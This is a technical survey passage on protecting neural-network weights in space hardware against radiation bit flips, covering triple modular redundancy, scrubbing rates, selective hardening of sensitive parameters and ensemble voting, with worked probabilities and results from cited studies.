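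In his Caltech lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give reliable answers when each of its parts sometimes misfires. He proposed feeding the same data to three identical machines and passing their outputs through a "majority organ". Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out the design rules for space and military computers that nobody could repair in use. Their analysis mainly concerned permanent failures, but the same arithmetic applies to flipped bits.

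### A vote on one weight

Take the 8-bit weight of 0.05 from earlier, stored as the integer 25. Suppose a particle flips the top bit of the second copy.

| | Bits | Integer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 00011001 | 25 |
| Copy B, damaged | 10011001 | −103 |
| Copy C | 00011001 | 25 |
| Majority in each column | 00011001 | 25 |

The voter handles each column separately. Its output is (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C), which takes five simple logic gates per bit, or 40 for this weight. Voting works much better here than averaging the copies, which would give about −18.

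A bitwise vote can give the correct result even when two copies are damaged. If a second particle flips the next bit of copy A, that copy becomes 89, but every column has at least two correct bits, so the result is still 25. A vote on whole words would have no majority, because 89, −103 and 25 all differ.

Whole-word voting has the advantage that it can report disagreement between the copies. A bitwise voter always produces an answer, and gives no warning when two copies have the same wrong bit. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a word voter that would need 50 simple gates and 24 comparison gates for an 8-bit weight.

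### When three copies beat one

Let p be the probability that a given copy of a bit is wrong, and assume that the copies fail independently. There are three ways for exactly two copies to be wrong, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The voted bit is therefore wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For small p, this is about 3p². An error probability of one in a thousand becomes about three in a million.

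The same reasoning applies to anything larger that either works or doesn't, such as a processor. If one module works with probability R, three voted modules work with probability

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

Subtracting R from this gives R(2R − 1)(1 − R), which is positive only if R is between one half and 1. If a module is more likely to be broken than working, triplicating it makes the system less reliable.

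This has an odd consequence for equipment that nobody repairs. Suppose a module fails at a constant rate, with a mean time to failure of M. It is still working at time t with probability e^(−t/M), so the voted system is working with probability

3e^(−2t/M) − 2e^(−3t/M)

The mean time to failure is the area under this curve, 3M/2 − 2M/3 = 5M/6, so a system of three copies fails sooner on average than a single copy. The first of the three copies fails after M/3 on average, and the system then lasts until one of the remaining two fails, which takes another M/2 on average.

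TMR still helps early on. At 0.1M, the probability of failure is 9.5% for a single module and 2.5% for the voted system. The advantage disappears at about 0.69M, when a single module has a 50% chance of having failed. Without repair, TMR therefore suits missions that are short compared with the life of one module.

### How often to scrub

Flipped bits are easier to repair than broken parts. A scrubber reads the three copies, takes a majority vote and writes the result back to all of them. Voting only when the network reads a weight corrects the value sent to the processor but leaves the damaged copy in memory. A later flip in another copy can then make the vote fail.

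Von Neumann showed that in a memory that makes occasional errors and never corrects them, each bit eventually becomes as likely to be wrong as right. At p = ½, the voting formula also gives ½, so three copies are no more reliable than one.

What matters is therefore the chance that a bit flips between scrubs. In the earlier example of ten million 8-bit weights (8 × 10⁷ bits) in low orbit, p is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ after 30 days, and an unprotected network has 1.2 wrong bits on average. With a bitwise vote, the expected number is

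8 × 10⁷ × 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

That is roughly one chance in 20 million that any weight is wrong at the end of the month.

The benefit shrinks quickly as p grows. At p = 0.01, an unprotected network has 800,000 wrong bits, and voting reduces that to about 24,000, 34 times fewer. This case is extreme, since reaching that p would take a whole day at the peak rate of a severe solar storm. After the worst five minutes of the storm, the unprotected network has about 2,800 wrong bits, and the one with voting has 0.3 on average.

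For N bits, an upset rate of r per day, a scrub every T days and a mission of D days, each interval produces about 3N(rT)² wrong voted bits. There are D/T intervals, so the total is

3Nr²TD

Halving the interval halves the number of errors. The table applies this to the same network over five years.

| Upset rate | Flips in one copy | Wrong voted bits, no scrubbing | Daily scrubbing | Hourly scrubbing |
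|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-orbit estimate | 73 | 0.0002 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Rate measured on JASON-2 | 70,000 | 180 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

In memory that resists radiation fairly well, three copies would probably last the whole mission without scrubbing. Memory like that on JASON-2 seems to need scrubbing at least daily, and hourly scrubbing is sensible if the satellite uses the network to steer. The three copies take up only 30 MB, so an hourly pass takes very little work. More frequent scrubbing is worthwhile during a storm, since a pass every minute would cut the number of wrong bits in the worst five minutes from 0.3 to about 0.06.

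Some chips repair flipped bits automatically. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, ECON-T, a data-compression chip for CERN, keeps its weights in triplicated registers with built-in correction rather than in SRAM. This prevents errors from accumulating between reloads.

### Where to take the vote

A voter can compare stored bits, each layer's outputs, or the final answers of three complete networks. Yan and colleagues propose comparing stored bits, with three copies of each parameter held in SRAM and a vote whenever the processor fetches that parameter. The 5 × 10⁻⁸ figure above applies to this design.

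Suppose instead that three complete networks run in parallel and the voter compares only their outputs. After 30 days without scrubbing, the probability q that a given network contains at least one flip is about 70%, as before. The probability that at least two of the three contain a flip is 3q² − 2q³, or about 78%. Triplication makes things worse by this measure because each network is more likely to be damaged than intact.

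But most flips leave a network's answer unchanged, and *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) also found that only a small portion of upsets caused classification errors. If one flip in 100 ruins a network, a single network has a 1.2% chance of failing within the 30 days, and the chance that at least two of three fail is 0.04%. Even then, the two ruined networks outvote the good one only if they give the same wrong answer. Otherwise the voter receives three different answers and can raise an alarm.

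Voting after each layer lies in between. If the network has 50 layers of equal size, the chance that at least two copies of the same layer contain a flip is about 0.17% for any one layer, and about 8% that this happens somewhere in the network. These figures also overstate the danger, because two damaged copies of a layer may have errors in different neurons, and a vote on each signal would remove both.

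| What the voter compares | Chance that flips coincide in two copies of the same unit, over 30 days | Protection beyond stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers of three networks | 78% | Arithmetic and control circuits |
| Outputs of 50 equal layers | 8% | Arithmetic within each layer |
| Stored bits | 0.000005% | None |

Lyons and Vanderkulk found the same pattern in computers. In their example, a machine has to run for as long as its mean time to failure, and it has a 37% chance of doing so. Triplicating the whole machine lowers that chance to 31%. Splitting it into 67 modules and triplicating each, with votes between modules, raises the chance to 95%, and 1,000 modules would give 98.8%. Beyond that, the added voters fail often enough to cancel the benefit.

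Voting on the stored bits is the best of the three choices for protecting weights from radiation damage. It can't catch arithmetic errors, because the weights that come out of the vote go through only one calculation. Voting on final answers can catch those errors if each network runs on its own hardware. A designer who needs both kinds of protection can vote on the bits in memory and also duplicate or triplicate the processor.

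### What defeats the vote

The formulas above assume a perfect voter. If the voter itself gives the wrong result with probability ε, and each input is wrong with probability η, von Neumann calculated that the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each input has an error rate η of 1% and the voter has an error rate ε of 0.1%, the output is wrong 0.13% of the time, mostly because of voter errors. If ε is one sixth or more, the output is less reliable than a single input whenever the inputs are right more often than wrong.

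The usual remedy is to triplicate the voter as well. In the design that Lyons and Vanderkulk analyse, each copy of a module has its own voter, so one failed voter corrupts the input to only one copy of the next module. But the system eventually has to produce a single output, which can't be more reliable than the last part that produces it. This is a small problem for weights in ordinary memory, because the voter is tiny compared with the memory and a brief pulse in it corrupts only one read. It is more serious on an FPGA, where a flip in the configuration memory can break the voter until something reloads the circuit.

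A worse problem is a single particle that hits two copies. In the 30-day example, the three copies together receive about 3.6 upsets, and the chance that independent flips defeat the vote is 5 × 10⁻⁸. If only one upset in 67 million flipped the same bit in two copies, the risk would double. Scrubbing doesn't help, because both copies are corrupted at the same moment. The reliability of a voted memory therefore probably depends much more on the physical placement of the copies than on the 3p² formula.

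In the flight record mentioned earlier, one particle flipped the lowest bit of two bytes 512 bytes apart. Two copies stored at that spacing would have suffered identical damage, so distance between addresses does not guarantee that a particle will damage only one copy. The copies should be physically far apart, preferably on separate chips.

Evidence from FPGAs supports this. In heavy-ion tests that Flad and colleagues cite, multi-bit upsets made up 21% of events in a 150 nm device and 59% in a 65 nm one. Another study they describe found that double flips corrupted triplicated circuits about 400 times as often as single flips. Careful placement can help. One layout tool improved tolerance of configuration flips by up to 85 times without using more of the chip than ordinary TMR, although the circuits ran 22% slower. But Flad and colleagues found no published rule for how far apart the copies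 must be on a given generation of chip.

Copies can also share a mistake from the start. If the computer loads all three from one flash image that already contains a flip, they agree and the voter passes on the wrong value. The same thing happens when redundant processors read one set of weights. In Tedeschi and colleagues' accelerator, two halves of the chip can repeat the same calculation and compare results, but both receive the same stream of weights. The comparison can't reveal a wrong weight, so error-correcting code and scrubbers have to protect the memory.

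Wilson, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Neutron Radiation Testing of a TMR VexRiscv Soft Processor on SRAM-Based FPGAs*, show how much these shared parts matter. They tested an ordinary processor running Linux on an FPGA in a neutron beam. Triplication with continuous scrubbing cut its failure rate by a factor of ten. In their earlier work, a simpler processor without an operating system or external memory had improved by a factor of 33.

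To find out why the protected version still failed 69 times, Wilson and colleagues replayed all 100,371 configuration flips recorded in the beam, one at a time, and repeated the series 20 times. Only 54 flips caused a failure, and these would explain about 40 of the 69. Most of these flips were in areas with wiring for the external memory, and the design tool couldn't triplicate that memory's connections to the outside. Some areas also carried clock or reset lines for two copies, so one flip could disable both. They suspect that multi-bit upsets and flips in memory they weren't monitoring caused the rest of the failures.

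### The price

Three copies take three times the memory. This adds only 20 MB for ten million 8-bit weights, but a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights would grow from 14 GB to 42 GB. Reading all three copies each time also triples the memory traffic for weights. Running the network from one copy and comparing the three only when scrubbing reduces this traffic, but a harmful flip in that copy then stays active until the next scrub.

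Memory is also where the case for TMR is weakest. ECC needs far fewer extra bits to correct a single flip. For a 100-bit block, Yan and colleagues calculate that it adds 3.5% as many bits as TMR does. Compression can also reduce the memory that redundant copies need. *ESupNNet* (2026) describes a method that stores copies of compressed layers, votes on them and reconstructs the weights, with some loss of accuracy.

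Triplicating the calculation costs more than the name suggests, because the voters take up space and slow the circuit down.

| Design | Size compared with one copy | Effect on speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with 67 voted modules | 3.2 times | Not given | Lyons and Vanderkulk |
| Computer with 1,000 voted modules | About 6 times | Not given | Lyons and Vanderkulk |
| Linux processor on an FPGA | 4.1 times the logic | Same clock, with less margin | Wilson and colleagues |
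| FPGA circuit, triplicated gate by gate | 4.5 to 7.5 times | About half | Flad and colleagues |

Power rises as well, though not always in proportion to size. Tedeschi and colleagues consider tripling the area hard to accommodate on small satellites. They triplicated only their accelerator's controller, which takes up about a tenth of the accelerator. For the arithmetic, they used two copies and retried whenever the results differed. The complete design, including ECC on its memory interface, is 15% larger than the unprotected one. In its redundant mode, it takes 70 to 90% longer and uses 88 to 123% more energy, depending on the type of layer.

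A single processor can also run the same calculation three times and vote on the results, which takes extra time instead of extra hardware. This protects against a brief pulse in the arithmetic circuits, because the pulse is unlikely to recur. It doesn't protect against a flipped weight, because all three runs use the same wrong value.

These costs may be one reason why research groups rarely combine TMR with configuration scrubbing, test the result in a particle beam and report its failure rate. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found that only one group, Sabogal and colleagues, had done all three.

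### Can fewer than three copies be enough?

Although neural networks have some built-in tolerance of errors, Phatak and Koren (1995) proved in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets* that a feedforward network (one whose signals pass only from input to output) needs at least triple redundancy to tolerate every possible single fault. The result holds whatever the network's layout, activation function or task.

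One method copies the hidden neurons and uses the sums in the next layer in place of a separate voter. Two copies are not enough. Suppose an output neuron outputs yes when its sum is positive, and a hidden neuron should contribute +1. Two copies contribute +2, but if one sticks at −1, the sum is 0, which gives no answer. Three copies contribute +3, and if one sticks at −1, the sum is +1 and the output is still yes.

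The proof assumes that faults are permanent, with a weight or neuron stuck at some value. The network's answers must stay correct after any single fault, without any outside mechanism that detects or repairs it.

Most practical systems do have such a mechanism, so they can use less redundancy without contradicting the theorem. According to NASA, some early space computers used TMR for their logic but only two copies of their memory. When one memory showed an error, the computer switched to the other, and failed only if both had errors at the same location. ECC needs even less redundancy because it restores the correct weight before the network uses it.

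Three copies is only a lower bound for complete fault tolerance when ordinary sums replace the majority voter. Phatak and Koren usually needed many more in their simulations, and they concluded that conventional triplication with a majority voter was the best choice for most networks. The first extra copy brought the largest gain in partial tolerance. A majority voter is even more useful for floating-point weights. If a flip in the top exponent bit turns one copy of a weight into 10³⁷, no practical number of correct copies can balance it in a sum, but a majority vote discards it.

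## Protecting only the most sensitive parameters

Most of the extra memory in full triplication holds copies of bits that would do little harm if flipped. Selective TMR triplicates only the parts of a network that are most sensitive to flips.

### Choosing what to copy

The designer first ranks the parts of the network by how much harm a flip in each does, as measured by fault injection or estimated from gradients or curvature. A part can be a single bit, a bit position, a channel (one filter and the feature map it produces) or a whole layer. The designer then stores two extra copies of each part and adds a voter, starting with the highest-ranked part and stopping when the expected error is low enough or the memory runs out.

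Protecting any bit, important or not, takes two extra bits of memory, so starting with the bits whose flips do the most harm removes the most risk for the memory added. As memory is added, the remaining risk falls steeply at first and then levels off, because flipping each further bit would do less harm than flipping the one before.

Whether a layer is worth protecting also depends on its size. The made-up network from earlier had 800 harmful bits among 16,000 in its early layer and 3,200 among 32 million in its late layer. Triplicating the early layer removes 20% of the risk for 0.05% of the overhead of full triplication. Triplicating the late layer removes the rest but adds the other 99.95% of the overhead. Copying only the 4,000 harmful bits would remove all of the risk for about 0.01%, but the hardware would then need a list of which bits have copies, which it doesn't need if the same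 bit position is protected in every weight.

Copying individual bits is more practical in a small chip such as ECON-T. The bit counts given earlier settle, for storage, the choice that Baldi and colleagues pose between its small and large versions:

| Version | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | Total with sensitive bits triplicated | Total with all bits triplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,240 | 10,240 | 30,720 | 30,720 |
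| Medium | 12,720 | 8,080 | 28,880 | 38,160 |
| Large | 61,344 | about 4,000 | about 69,300 | 184,032 |

Protecting only the most sensitive parameters cuts the large network's overhead from 200% to 13%, but that network still needs more than twice as many bits as the fully triplicated small network. The medium network takes the least storage.

### A quarter of the overhead in ResNet56

Yan and colleagues estimated how well partial triplication would protect ResNet56. They report that it would reduce the largest accuracy loss a single flip can cause from 28 percentage points to 2.08, with 24% of the overhead of full triplication. Partial ECC would give the same result with 23% of the memory overhead of full ECC, and with 25% of that overhead the loss would fall to 0.27 points.

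These figures can't cover every kind of flip, because flipping one unprotected top exponent bit could still cause a loss of about 70 points. All three losses match those from the worst sign flips: 28 points in the first layer, 2.08 in the second residual stack and 0.27 in the third. Yan and colleagues don't say which bits the 24% covers.

Layer sizes probably explain why the figure is about a quarter. The next table combines the sign-flip losses with the number of weights in a standard ResNet56, which has about 855,000.

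| Layers with triplicated sign bits | Share of all sign bits | Worst remaining loss from a sign flip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1 points |
| First layer | 0.05% | 6.4 points |
| First layer and stack 1 | 4.9% | 2.1 points |
| First layer and stacks 1 and 2 | 23.8% | 0.9 points |
| All except stack 3 | 24.5% | 0.27 points |
| All | 100% | 0 |

The worst loss falls in steps because it changes only once all the most harmful bits are protected. Protecting the first layer reduces it by more than 21 points and adds almost no overhead, while protecting the third stack takes three quarters of the overhead and reduces it by 0.27 points. If the network has the standard layout, 5% of the overhead should be enough to reduce the worst loss to 2.1 points.

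Protection should start with the top exponent bit of each weight. Storing two extra copies of that bit adds only 6.25% to the memory of a 32-bit network, about 3% of the overhead of full triplication. Also copying the sign bits in every layer except stack 3 raises that share to about 4%. The lower exponent bits would still be unprotected, and Yan and colleagues don't report separate losses for them.

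### One bit in one layer of LeNet-5

In *Evaluation and Mitigation of Weight-Related Single Event Upsets*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2024) combined selective triplication with a method that has less overhead. They flipped random bits in the weights of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and classed the resulting accuracy as benign, poor or critical.

The first remedy was weight limiting, which keeps weights within a set range. When there were few flips, it eliminated nearly all the poor and critical cases. Limiting probably works less well as flips accumulate because a flip can make a weight wrong while leaving it within the range, for example by changing its sign.

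For larger numbers of flips, they added TMR for one critical bit in one critical layer. Together, the two methods kept 98% of cases benign and saved 99.3% of the hardware that full triplication would need. This is a very good tradeoff, but a 2% failure rate could still be too high for a satellite that uses its network to steer.

The critical layer was probably the sixth, which is fully connected. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Weight-Related Single Event Upsets* gives layer sizes that put 10,164 of the network's 44,426 parameters in this layer. If the parameters are 32-bit numbers, one bit from each of those 10,164 makes up 0.7% of all the network's bits, which matches the reported saving. One bit per weight in the third layer of an 8-bit network would match equally well, but limiting is most useful for floating-point weights. With 32-bit parameters, the copies take about 2.5 kB, compared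 with 355 kB for full triplication.

### Selective hardening in FPGAs

In an FPGA, the designer can also triplicate the circuits for particular layers. Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*, did this for two tiny networks, one with 19 weights for identifying iris species and one with 1,848 for recognizing handwritten digits. They put each layer in its own area of the chip so they could trace every configuration flip to a layer. They flipped every configuration bit in the tested area for the iris network and made about 13 million random flips for the digit network.

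They called an error critical if it changed the predicted class and tolerable if it changed only the output values. In the iris network, tolerable errors were about four times as common as critical ones. The hidden layer was the more vulnerable of that network's two layers. In the digit network, the last layer was the most vulnerable.

They then tested the hardened circuits in neutron beams. Triplicating only the hidden layer of the iris network cut its error rate by 64%, compared with about 85% for triplicating the whole network. (The paper's summary gives a different figure, 68% of faults masked.) Selective triplication increased the circuit area by 45%, while full triplication usually adds 200% or more, so the selective version achieved about three quarters of the error reduction with less than a quarter of the added area. In the digit network, selective hardening masked 40% of faults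 with only 8% more area.

These networks are far smaller than any a satellite would need, and the injected flips changed circuits rather than weights in memory. A larger design, in *Research on Spaceborne Neural Network Accelerator and Its Fault Tolerance Design* (2024), runs a 16-bit ResNet18 that classifies satellite images. It uses a different method for each part of the system:

- **Control:** Three copies of the instruction parser vote on each instruction. When the researchers flipped one instruction bit per image without this protection, 43% of runs crashed and 41% gave a wrong class.
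- **First layer:** The chip computes this layer three times and votes on the results. In tests of four layers, flipping one output bit in a thousand in the first layer cut accuracy from 91% to 7%. The next most sensitive layer still left it at 84%.
- **Weights:** Two checksums protect the weights, since repeating the calculation can't correct them.

The first checksum adds up the weights, and the second adds up each weight times its position. If weight j is wrong by δ, the first sum is off by δ and the second by jδ, so dividing the second error by the first gives the position. However, the published formula numbers positions from zero, so an error in the first weight changes only the first sum, which the scheme treats as a damaged checksum. Numbering from one would fix this.

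The design's main result is a fivefold increase in error tolerance for less than 15% more hardware. The fivefold figure applies to flips in the computed signals, where the error rate that lowered accuracy by about 10 points rose from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. For flips in stored weights, the error rate that lowered accuracy to about 80% rose only from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

### Changing the protection in flight

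RECON, an FPGA accelerator for networks that label every pixel of an image, also triplicates its control logic (Sabogal, George and Crum, 2021, *Reconfigurable Framework for Resilient Semantic Segmentation for Space Applications*). This logic is permanently protected because a fault there can freeze the system, and recovery may require a slow reset. Faults in the arithmetic usually just corrupt an image, and reloading that part of the circuit is quick.

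The arithmetic circuits can run in a fast mode without redundancy or a slower triplicated mode. A controller estimates the upset rate from sensors or a model of the orbit. When the rate crosses a threshold, the controller switches modes by reloading part of the FPGA while the rest keeps running. The satellite can therefore use the fast mode for most of its orbit and the triplicated mode in places such as the South Atlantic Anomaly.

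On a small commercial chip, the largest of Sabogal and colleagues' three test networks processed 1.12 images per second in fast mode and 0.41 in triplicated mode. A satellite that needed triplicated mode a tenth of the time would average about 1.05 images per second, or about 2.5 times the rate of one that always used triplicated mode. Fast mode processed about four times as many images per unit of energy. In their models of several orbits, switching between modes gave 1.5 to 3 times the useful output of a fixed design.

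Triplicating the control logic raised its share of the chip's logic cells from 9% to 43%. Both modes read the network's weights from ordinary memory, which needs its own protection.

### Duplicating selected kernels

Storing two copies of a weight takes less memory than storing three, but when two copies differ, there is no majority to show which is correct. *FT-DeepNets* (Baek, Chen and colleagues) uses averaging instead. It duplicates selected kernels (the small grids of weights in convolutional layers) and either averages the two sets of weights before the calculation or runs both sets and averages the resulting feature maps.

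They tried this on a network that detects objects in thermal images for a self-driving car. They set a random 1% of the weights and 1% of the feature-map values to zero, and chose the kernels to copy by adding up the sizes of their weights. The intact network had a mean average precision of 0.49, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Share of kernels copied | Score with errors | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
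| No copies | 0% | 0.26 | 119 |
| Average the weights | 20% | 0.35 | 103 |
| Average the weights | 50% | 0.36 | 100 |
| Average the feature maps | 20% | 0.32 | 65 |
| Average the feature maps | 50% | 0.37 | 69 |

With weight averaging, the first 20% of copies raised the score by 0.09, and the next 30% raised it by only 0.01.

Averaging halves the error when one copy is stuck at zero. But like the sums used in place of a voter, it can't cancel the huge value that a flipped exponent bit produces. Baek and colleagues suggest that their approach extends to other types of error, but for floating-point weights it would need a way to discard the faulty copy. *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* (2024) also duplicates selected filters, but builds error correction into the network.

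### What a ranking can miss

The main objection to selective protection is that a ranking comes from one network, one set of test data and one kind of fault, so it may miss bits that do harm under other conditions. Even a few missed bits limit the benefit. One search missed 676 of the medium ECON-T network's 8,080 sensitive bits, so triplicating only the sensitive bits it found would cut the number of harmful flips by a factor of only 12, even with a perfect voter.

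The effect of network depth can depend on the type of fault. The ResNet18 accelerator study found that flips in the first layer's output did less harm in deeper ResNets, but when Yan and colleagues flipped the signs of that layer's weights, the harm was greater in deeper ResNets. Both results may be right, because a wrong weight affects a whole feature map, while later layers can more easily mask scattered errors in the output.

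Libano and colleagues found that neutrons and simulated flips produced similar error patterns in their unprotected iris network, which they take as a sign that vulnerability may depend on the network rather than on the source of the errors. This gives some support to using fault injection in place of beam tests, but the network had only 19 weights. The most vulnerable layer also differed between their two networks, so a designer can't simply reuse a ranking of layers from another network.

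Average accuracy can hide harm to rare classes. In the thermal-image test, errors cut the score by 27% for cars and 72% for traffic cones. Copying half the kernels and averaging the weights recovered about half of the loss for cars but only a fifth for cones. Baek and colleagues attribute the car class's robustness to its larger share of the training data. A designer who needs to detect cones reliably should therefore measure their score separately when ranking the kernels.

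Better searches can reduce these gaps. For example, *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Protect Deep Neural Networks from Soft Errors* trains a program to choose which bits to protect and compares its choices with simply protecting the top bits. The ResNet18 accelerator study suggests repeating more layers in deeper networks and adding redundancy when radiation increases.

For floating-point weights, the top exponent bit is the safest one to protect first, because the danger of flipping it comes from the number format and doesn't depend on the test images. Engineers can also keep this protection when they upload a retrained network, whereas to protect selected layers or kernels they would need to measure sensitivity again.

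## Ensembles: voting among different networks

If a flipped bit ruins one of three identical copies of a network, the other two outvote it. But if the network itself mistakes snow for cloud, all three copies make the same mistake. An ensemble instead uses several differently trained networks, and a combiner merges their outputs into one answer. Because the networks make partly different mistakes, the ensemble can correct some of those mistakes as well as mask a damaged member. *Diversity and Adjudication* (2015) calls the use of identical copies replication and the use of different versions diversity.

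Diversity also changes what a mismatch means. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) considers two networks whose answers a voter compares. If the networks are identical, their outputs should always match, so any difference points to a fault. If they are different, they sometimes disagree even when both are working properly, and the voter has to report "undecided".

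### How much the errors overlap

An ensemble can correct a mistake only if some members get the answer right. Gao and colleagues measure this with the disagreement between two networks,

(b + c) / m

where m is the number of test images, b is the number that only the first network classifies correctly, and c is the number that only the second does. Suppose two networks are each 92% accurate on 1,000 images, so each gets 80 wrong. If they fail on the same 80, the disagreement is zero and the second network adds nothing. If their errors are independent, they share only about six, and the disagreement is 14.7%.

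If errors were independent, a majority vote among three networks that are each 92% accurate would be right 3 × 0.92² − 2 × 0.92³ = 98.2% of the time. Real ensembles gain much less because all the networks tend to misclassify the same blurred or ambiguous images.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how much the errors of small image classifiers overlap. Even when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights, their errors had a correlation of nearly 0.60 (0 means independent and 1 means identical). In a simple model where three networks are all right or all wrong together on 60% of images and err independently on the rest, the correlation is 0.6 and the majority is right 94.5% of the time. Other error patterns with the same correlation give majority accuracies from 89% to 95%, so a vote can do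 worse than a single network.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a useful measure of this shortfall, although it concerns programs rather than networks. Redundancy effectiveness is the actual gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. In the 94.5% case, voting gains 2.5 of the expected 6.2 points, so its redundancy effectiveness is 40%.

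Training networks to make different mistakes has not solved the problem. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the average correlation to zero with a special training objective, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving each network data from a different simulated sensor reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to match independent systems.

Training an ensemble's members by very different methods can make it much more accurate. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) combined ResNet-50 with ALIGN, a model trained on images and their captions. Separately, they were 76.5% and 75.5% accurate on ImageNet, and together they reached 83.4%. In the study, the gain grew as the members' errors became less correlated.

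Inaccurate networks also disagree a lot, so high disagreement alone doesn't mean that voting will help. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) therefore divides disagreement by the average error rate, and proves that majority voting can't improve accuracy much when this ratio is small. For two networks with 92% accuracy, the ratio is about 1.8 if their errors are independent and 0.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, ignoring cases where both give different wrong answers.

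### Votes, probabilities and raw scores

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The combiner can count the members' votes, average their probabilities (often called soft voting) or average their raw scores. These methods often have similar accuracy when all members are healthy, but they can behave very differently when a floating-point member is damaged.

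Suppose three networks, A, B and C, each label a satellite image as cloud, sea or land, and the correct answer is cloud. In network C, a flip in the top exponent bit has changed a last-layer weight for sea from 0.05 to 1.7 × 10³⁷. The weight's input is 1, so the score for sea is also about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

| Network | Raw scores for cloud, sea, land | Probabilities | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 1 | 97.6%, 1.8%, 0.7% | Cloud |
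| B | 5, 3, 1 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | Cloud |
| C, damaged | 6, 1.7 × 10³⁷, 1 | 0%, 100%, 0% | Sea |
| Combined | 5.7, 5.7 × 10³⁶, 1 | 61.4%, 37.8%, 0.7% | Cloud, by 2 to 1 |

Averaging the raw scores gives "sea", and would even with a thousand more healthy networks. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct answer because no network can contribute more than 100% to a class.

Averaging probabilities can also fail. A damaged network that is certain of the wrong class adds 1 to that class's total, so the healthy networks' combined lead for the right class must exceed 1. Here the leads are 0.96 and 0.75, which is enough. If A and B had each given cloud 55% and sea 40%, their combined lead would have been only 0.3, and averaging would have chosen sea. A majority vote would still have chosen cloud. But when A and B disagree, a majority vote lets C decide, however unsure A and B are.

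A damaged network can also output NaN, which makes any average NaN. The combiner should therefore discard invalid outputs before averaging.

In *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks* (2022), Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared averaging the members' raw scores, called logits, with averaging their probabilities, without bit flips. Averaging raw scores left accuracy about the same but made the ensembles more confident, because the member with the largest scores dominated the average. In an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, average confidence rose from 89% to 96%. The calibration error, roughly the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 3.0% to 7.4%. In a related method that also adds random variation within each member, average confidence in wrong answers on very noisy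 images rose from 51% to 95%.

They recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical systems, where wrong answers should look uncertain. They also cite earlier work that found averaging represents uncertainty better than voting, since a vote discards how confident each network was. The flip example gives a second reason to avoid raw scores when the weights are floating-point.

### Shallow networks in place of three deep copies

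Gao and colleagues built an ensemble to replace triplication on an FPGA. Their reference design was a 110-layer ResNet protected by TMR. Instead of three copies of it, they used three or four ResNets with 20, 32, 44 or 56 layers, all trained on CIFAR-10.

Gao and colleagues used the same building block in every member and varied only the depth, rather than making the members as different as possible. If each member can recognize images that the others can't, losing one greatly reduces accuracy. For reliability, the members should overlap enough in what they recognize that the remaining ones can compensate.

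The ResNet-20 was 90.7% accurate and the ResNet-110 was 92.67% accurate. All five ensembles reached about 94%. Three networks only as accurate as the ResNet-20 would have reached 97.6% by majority vote if their errors were independent, so overlapping errors lowered the ensembles' accuracy by more than three points. The ensembles were still more accurate than the much deeper ResNet-110, which would have stayed at 92.67% if triplicated.

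Choosing the most accurate networks didn't always give the best ensemble. The ensemble of ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-44 did worse when ResNet-56 replaced either ResNet-32 or ResNet-44, because ResNet-56 complemented the others less well. Adding ResNet-20 to the ensemble of ResNet-32, ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 also made it worse.

| Resource | Three-member ensemble compared with one ResNet-110 |
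|---|---|
| Logic cells and registers | About 1.7 times |
| Multiplier blocks | 0.75 times |
| On-chip memory | 1.19 times |
| Time per image | Similar |

Triplication would need at least three times as much of every resource. The triplicated ResNet-110 didn't fit on the chip, so Gao and colleagues tested it with one real copy and two streams of recorded correct outputs.

The ensemble saves logic because its accelerators are smaller, not directly because it has fewer weights. Each small network ran on an accelerator with a quarter of the multipliers that the ResNet-110 used, and still finished in about the same time. The ensemble also needs less weight memory. In their standard layouts, the ResNets with 20, 32 and 44 layers have about 1.4 million weights in total, compared with 1.7 million in one ResNet-110 and 5.2 million in three copies.

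To test reliability, Gao and colleagues flipped bits that define the FPGA's processing elements, the units that do the multiplications. They first found the bits that, when flipped, changed any of a network's internal signals, about 31% of the bits the design used. They then flipped each of these bits and ran 4,000 test images. This would have taken more than three years on one board, so they used 20 boards for two months.

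In the single small ResNets, 12 to 13% of these flips reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. The ensembles stayed above 90% accuracy for almost all the flips, and were more accurate than the triplicated ResNet-110 in 96 to 99.8% of cases, depending on the ensemble. When Gao and colleagues simulated a complete failure by making one member stop or finish too early, average accuracy was still above 93%.

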